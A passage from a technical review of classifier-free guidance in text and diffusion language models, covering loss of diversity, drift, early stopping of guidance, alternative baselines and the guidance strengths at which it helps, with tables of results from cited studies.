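| 3 | 12.8% | 29.6% | 57.6% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 13.4% | 84.5% | 1.64 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 1.05 |

Variety increases at first because the best ending is rare and guidance makes it more common. Variety then falls once that ending dominates. If the best ending had also been the most common, variety would have fallen from the start.

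Few studies have measured the effects of guidance on text at several values of γ. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance lowered entropy. Their programming results remain the clearest sign of practical harm, since the model solved fewer problems in at least one case as γ rose. For molecules, Peysakhovich and Berman report no loss of diversity at γ = 2. This may be because their method combines many labels and so favours several kinds of good molecule at once, whereas a single quality token always pushes in the same direction.

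Giving up variety for a better average may be worthwhile for someone who wants one answer. When generating many candidates, it is better to use ordinary conditional sampling or weak guidance, or to spread the candidates over several values of γ.

### Drift away from the training data

Each guided token joins the text from which the model makes its next two predictions. The model learned to continue text that people wrote, so if guidance produces unusual text, both predictions may become less accurate. The ratio between them then contains more error, guidance magnifies that error, and the text becomes stranger still. Mu and colleagues raise a similar concern, that guidance seems to contradict the principle that models work best in conditions like those of training. They take its success on Llama 3.1 as a sign that it amplifies something the model has already learned.

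If the predictions are consistent, a common label limits how far the text can drift. As shown earlier, token-level guidance multiplies a text's unguided probability by [p(c|x) / p(c)]^γ and divides it by the normalisers. Each normaliser is at least 1 when γ is 1 or more, and p(c|x) can't exceed 1, so guidance can multiply a text's probability by at most 1 / p(c)^γ. If 42% of texts are good, the limit at γ = 3 is 13.5, whatever the length of the text. Text that the unguided model would almost never write therefore stays rare under guidance. For a label that applies to one text in 576, like the topic and format combinations of Fan and colleagues, the limit is about 191 million, which allows far more drift.

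Errors aren't subject to this limit. If the conditional prediction overstates a favourite style by 1% at each token, the excess at γ = 3 is about 3% per token, which can multiply to a factor of about 3 million over 500 tokens. Serious drift with a common quality label would therefore point to inconsistent predictions more than to the method itself. A developer could check for this inconsistency by testing, as described earlier, whether the ratios over a finished text multiply to more than 1 / p(c).

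Nobody appears to have tested drift in text directly, by measuring how much worse the two predictions become on guided text than on human text. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that turn guidance off partway through.

### Guiding only part of the text

Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues reported in 2024 that image models produce better pictures, individually and as a collection, when guidance acts only during a limited interval of denoising. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou and colleagues looked for the right moment to stop guiding masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden positions step by step.

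They recorded a guided generation for each prompt and picked seven points between 5% and 60% of the way through. From each point, they finished the text 24 times with guidance and 24 times without it. A point counted as safe if at least 90% of the unguided continuations met the constraint and guidance raised that rate by no more than 10 percentage points. They then stopped guidance at the earliest safe point with no unsafe points after it. The table shows some of their results at γ = 3, in percent.

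| Constraint | Success, guided throughout | Success, guidance stopped early | Prompts without a safe stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include three keywords | 82.8 | 81.9 | 27 |
| Include five keywords | 64.4 | 63.6 | 49 |
| Keep to a length | 82.1 | 83.7 | 27 |
| Express a sentiment | 66.6 | 70.8 | 46 |
| Meet several constraints | 89.0 | 86.7 | 18 |
| Use a keyword a set number of times | 93.5 | 96.4 | 4 |

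Across all 13 tasks, stopping guidance early never lowered performance by more than 2.4 points, partly because prompts without a safe stopping point kept their guidance to the end. In one very hard task, no prompt had a safe stopping point, so early stopping was identical to full guidance. But where Zhou and colleagues found a stopping point, it usually came early. In the keyword, length and sentiment tasks, between 55% and 78% of positions were still hidden at the median stopping point.

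On sentiment, late guidance did harm, since stopping it raised success by 4.2 points. It also made text less natural as measured by perplexity, which is lower when GPT-2 predicts the text more accurately. In new generations for the 905 prompts with a stopping point, early stopping reduced perplexity from 123 to 85 while success stayed almost the same (82% against 83%). This isn't proof of better writing, because dull or repetitive text can also have low perplexity. Early stopping also reduced the number of predictions per text from 128 to 84.

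Finding the stopping point this way takes hundreds of trial continuations per prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small predictor on signs such as the model's confidence. It worked about as well as the measured stopping points on familiar kinds of constraint but no better than chance on new ones. A simpler rule, using a fixed, later stopping point for each task, did better than either. When the model filled eight positions at a time, this rule raised success by 11.6 points over the individual stopping points but took 75 predictions per text instead of 43. The individual points mark where guidance becomes mostly unnecessary, and aren't the best places to stop if computation is plentiful.

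The reason for the early benefit is still unclear. Zhou and colleagues detected few steps at which guidance measurably raised the chance of success, and most of them were early. When they guided only those steps, most prompts that depended on guidance fell short of the success rate they reached with full guidance.

Stopping guidance doesn't undo mistakes already in the text. On 396 prompts where generation had failed, Zhou and colleagues hid three filled positions again and resumed guided generation. When they restarted from the earlier of two points, the success rate rose from 23% to between 37% and 41%. How they chose the positions made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from allowing any revision.

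Models that write from left to right can't revise in this way unless the program discards everything after the mistake. Stopping guidance early also has a different effect on them, because their first steps settle only the beginning of the text. If the label describes the whole document, guiding the opening may be enough, since a good opening makes good text more likely to follow. But when each sentence has its own label, guidance would have to restart at every sentence, and the program could at most stop it partway through each one.

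### Changing the baseline

#### Hiding uncertain tokens

*Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* keeps guidance on throughout but changes the baseline at each step. The model first makes its normal prediction from the tokens visible so far. The program then hides the 70% of visible tokens that the model is least confident about and uses the model's prediction from the remaining tokens as the baseline.

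The ratio now measures how strongly a candidate token depends on the uncertain part of the text, rather than on a label, and guidance strengthens that dependence. This could help when the model has written something correct but gives it too little weight afterwards, but it could also make the model follow an early mistake more closely.

The paper reports that the adaptive method outperformed both unguided sampling and guidance with a fixed baseline on LLaDA 8B. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 33.3%, against 29.4% for the fixed baseline and 26.1% without guidance. On Sudoku puzzles, the scores were 42%, 34% and 35%, in the same order. Guidance strength mattered little on ARC, the school science test, where accuracy was 47.8% at γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 and 47.6% at γ = 3.

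Jeon and Ham (2026) independently tested the same idea in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* and got mixed results. The table compares the accuracy reported in the two papers, in percent, on the tests they share.

| Test | Source | No guidance | Fixed baseline | Adaptive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Original paper | 45.5 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| ARC | Jeon and Ham | 43.3 | 42.4 | 45.7 |
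| PIQA | Original paper | 74.9 | 74.4 | 76.1 |
| PIQA | Jeon and Ham | 72.4 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K | Original paper | 70.7 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| GSM8K | Jeon and Ham | 46.7 | 36.7 | 34.7 |

The improvement on ARC reappears, but on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning, guidance reduced accuracy by 10 to 12 points. The unguided GSM8K scores differ by 24 points between the papers, so the test conditions clearly differed. Jeon and Ham also worked from the published description of the method, which they were comparing with their own. On two other models, they found that the adaptive baseline changed GSM8K accuracy by little more than a point. The larger drop is a warning that guidance can seriously harm reasoning, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

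Jeon and Ham suggest that masked tokens make a poor baseline in diffusion language models. These models learn to predict masked tokens, so masking the prompt gives them a different task rather than the same task without a condition. Label dropout avoids this problem.

The paper's own method needs no baseline prediction. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that gather information from other positions, and some draw mostly on distant text. The method takes the output of these heads, removes whatever the short-range heads in the same layer could supply, and amplifies the rest. On LLaDA 8B, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 46.7% to 48.4% with a single pass per step. On Llama 3.2 3B, which generates text from left to right, the gains were small and inconsistent. The method strengthens the use of distant context in general, so it can't replace guidance towards a particular label.

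#### A weaker model

In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) used a less thoroughly trained version of an image model as the baseline instead of the unconditional prediction. Jeon and Ham describe this as strengthening the components suppressed in the weaker model.

In a text model, both the strong and the weak model could receive the "good" token. Its effect would then largely cancel, and the ratio would measure how the strong model differs from the weak one. Suppose a grammatical error has a probability of 3% in the weak model and 1% in the strong one. At γ = 2, its weight is 0.03 · (1/3)², or about 0.3%. A typical fashion word that both models give the same probability has a ratio of 1, so this baseline wouldn't push Caesar's biography towards makeup.

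Guiding with a weak model can give too much weight to words that the weak model hasn't learned. If a technical term has a probability of 0.1% in the weak model and 2% in the strong one, its weight at γ = 2 is 40%, whether or not it is the best word. Contrastive decoding, which lowers the scores of tokens that a weaker language model rates as likely, has the same problem, so it uses a plausibility mask.

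Developers usually save earlier versions of a model during training, so a weak baseline for a control-token model would be easy to obtain. Guiding against this baseline would correct errors that shrink with training, including a weak response to the label if the earlier version responded even more weakly. It would not amplify the quality classifier beyond what the strong model had learned about the label, so it suits correcting bias better than finding text better than the good examples. No published experiment appears to have used this method with trained quality tokens.

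### When guidance tends to help

Guidance helps most clearly where the conditional prediction follows its condition too weakly, or where the conditional and unconditional predictions share a bias, such as repetition in image tokens. Zhou and colleagues measured task success at nine guidance strengths from γ = 1 to γ = 5, using the prompt as the condition. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for some of their tasks, including COLLIE, a set of structural constraints on text.

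| Constraint | γ = 1 | Best result | Best γ | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a length | 33 | 88 | 1.5 | 56 |
| Use no commas | 49 | 89 | 4.5 | 88 |
| Include five keywords | 32 | 66 | 2 | 60 |
| Express a sentiment | 59 | 67 | 1.5 | 58 |
| Use a keyword a set number of times | 84 | 98 | 2 | 84 |
| Easier COLLIE task | 89 | 90 | 2 | 72 |
| Harder COLLIE task | 8 | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Guidance helped most on constraints that the model could meet but often missed. The model already completed the easier COLLIE task nearly every time, so it had little to gain there, and guidance couldn't supply the ability that the model lacked on the harder one.

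Fan and colleagues' results for topic and format labels suggest that the label also has to carry information about the text. But an informative label's ratio has a higher ceiling, so the label does more damage when it conflicts with the prompt. The fashion label is an extreme case, both in how much information it carries and in how much damage it does when it conflicts with the prompt.

Moderate guidance is the safest default. The best γ was between 1.5 and 2 in eight of the 13 tasks, and in four tasks success at γ = 5 was no better than without guidance. Strong guidance would still be risky with better predictions, because token-level guidance can lower quality even with a perfect model, as the example with S and R showed.

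The best guidance strength also differs between prompts within a task, so choosing a single γ by its average result can hide losses on some prompts. When a keyword had to appear a set number of times, average success rose from 84% to 98% at the best γ, but Zhou and colleagues classed 29% of the prompts as harmed by guidance over the range they tested. The share was 30% on Dream-7B, another diffusion language model.
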